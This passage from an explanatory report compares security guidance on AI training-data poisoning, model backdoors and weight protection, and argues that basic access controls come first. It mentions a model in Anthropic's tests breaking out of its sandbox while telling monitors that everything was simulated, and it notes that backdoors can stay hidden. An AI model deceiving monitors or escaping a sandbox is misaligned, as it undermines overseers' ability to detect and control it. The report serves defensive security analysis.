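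Some of the advice appears weak against backdoors. When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers them. Souly and colleagues' experiments, published five months later, suggest that this does little against a backdoor. The guidance also treats sudden changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack and gradual changes as natural drift, but an untriggered backdoor causes neither.

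In 2024 the US standards body NIST extended its Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for software producers, to generative AI. The main additions are to check training and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering before use, and to protect model weights as well as code.

The NCSC and CISA led work on a separate set of international guidelines, published in 2023. These advise developers to compute hashes or signatures for model files and datasets as soon as training ends, which is earlier than NVIDIA signs its models. In 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a baseline of 13 principles for AI security, based on a British government code. It requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share and to document where public training data came from, since poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all.

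All this guidance is strongest on checks that can be done with a hash, such as whether a file has changed. It is weaker on whether the original file was safe. The NSA guidance acknowledges that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" and says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

### The argument that the basics come first

Many security specialists would say that this focus on weight theft and data poisoning is misplaced, because actual losses came from neglecting ordinary controls. The public cases largely support them. Google did not compare badge records with the location of a laptop. LiteLLM had not pinned the version of a scanner, and Mercor lost data as a result. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview by guessing an address, which would not have worked if each account had proper permissions. Anthropic published its own source code because a packaging list was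 missing one line, and it left its test machines connected to the internet.

"Neglect" is a slightly harsh word for some of these cases. OpenAI already had a waiting period for new packages when the TanStack attack hit, but had not yet applied it to two computers. xAI had a review rule. Both companies had chosen the right control but failed to apply it everywhere. Gekker and colleagues similarly write that cost, distribution and limited organisational capacity can delay a fix that already exists. The six measures their panel rated most cost-effective include shared incident-response playbooks and a library of security guidance, but no new hardware.

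That ranking deserves some caution because several of the writers work at Irregular, which sells expert security testing, and specifications for such testing are second on the list. The writers disclose this, and RAND arranged an independent review because of it.

Ordinary software controls carry over less well in a few cases. No access rule would have kept Pliny the Liberator's text out of DeepSeek's training data, because DeepSeek collected it from public pages. In Anthropic's tests, a sealed network would have prevented the break-ins, but several newer monitors would still have accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Ordinary software has no close equivalent of that weakness, because its programs do not write explanations for the people investigating them.

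The known cases are a biased sample. Companies find stolen files, leaked code and broken sandboxes with tools designed to detect them, or hear about them from outsiders, but a backdoor can stay hidden. The lack of confirmed backdoors in frontier models therefore does not show that ordinary controls are enough to protect against tampering.

Developers shouldn't treat basic access controls as secondary. Limiting who can write to datasets, training code and checkpoint storage leaves most insiders with no opportunity to tamper, and takes far less work than searching a finished model for a backdoor. These limits do least to stop tampering by people whose contributions the developer wants, such as contractors who write training examples and strangers who publish on the web. The developer accepts their material, so it will have a correct signature and an accurate provenance record even if it is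 malicious.
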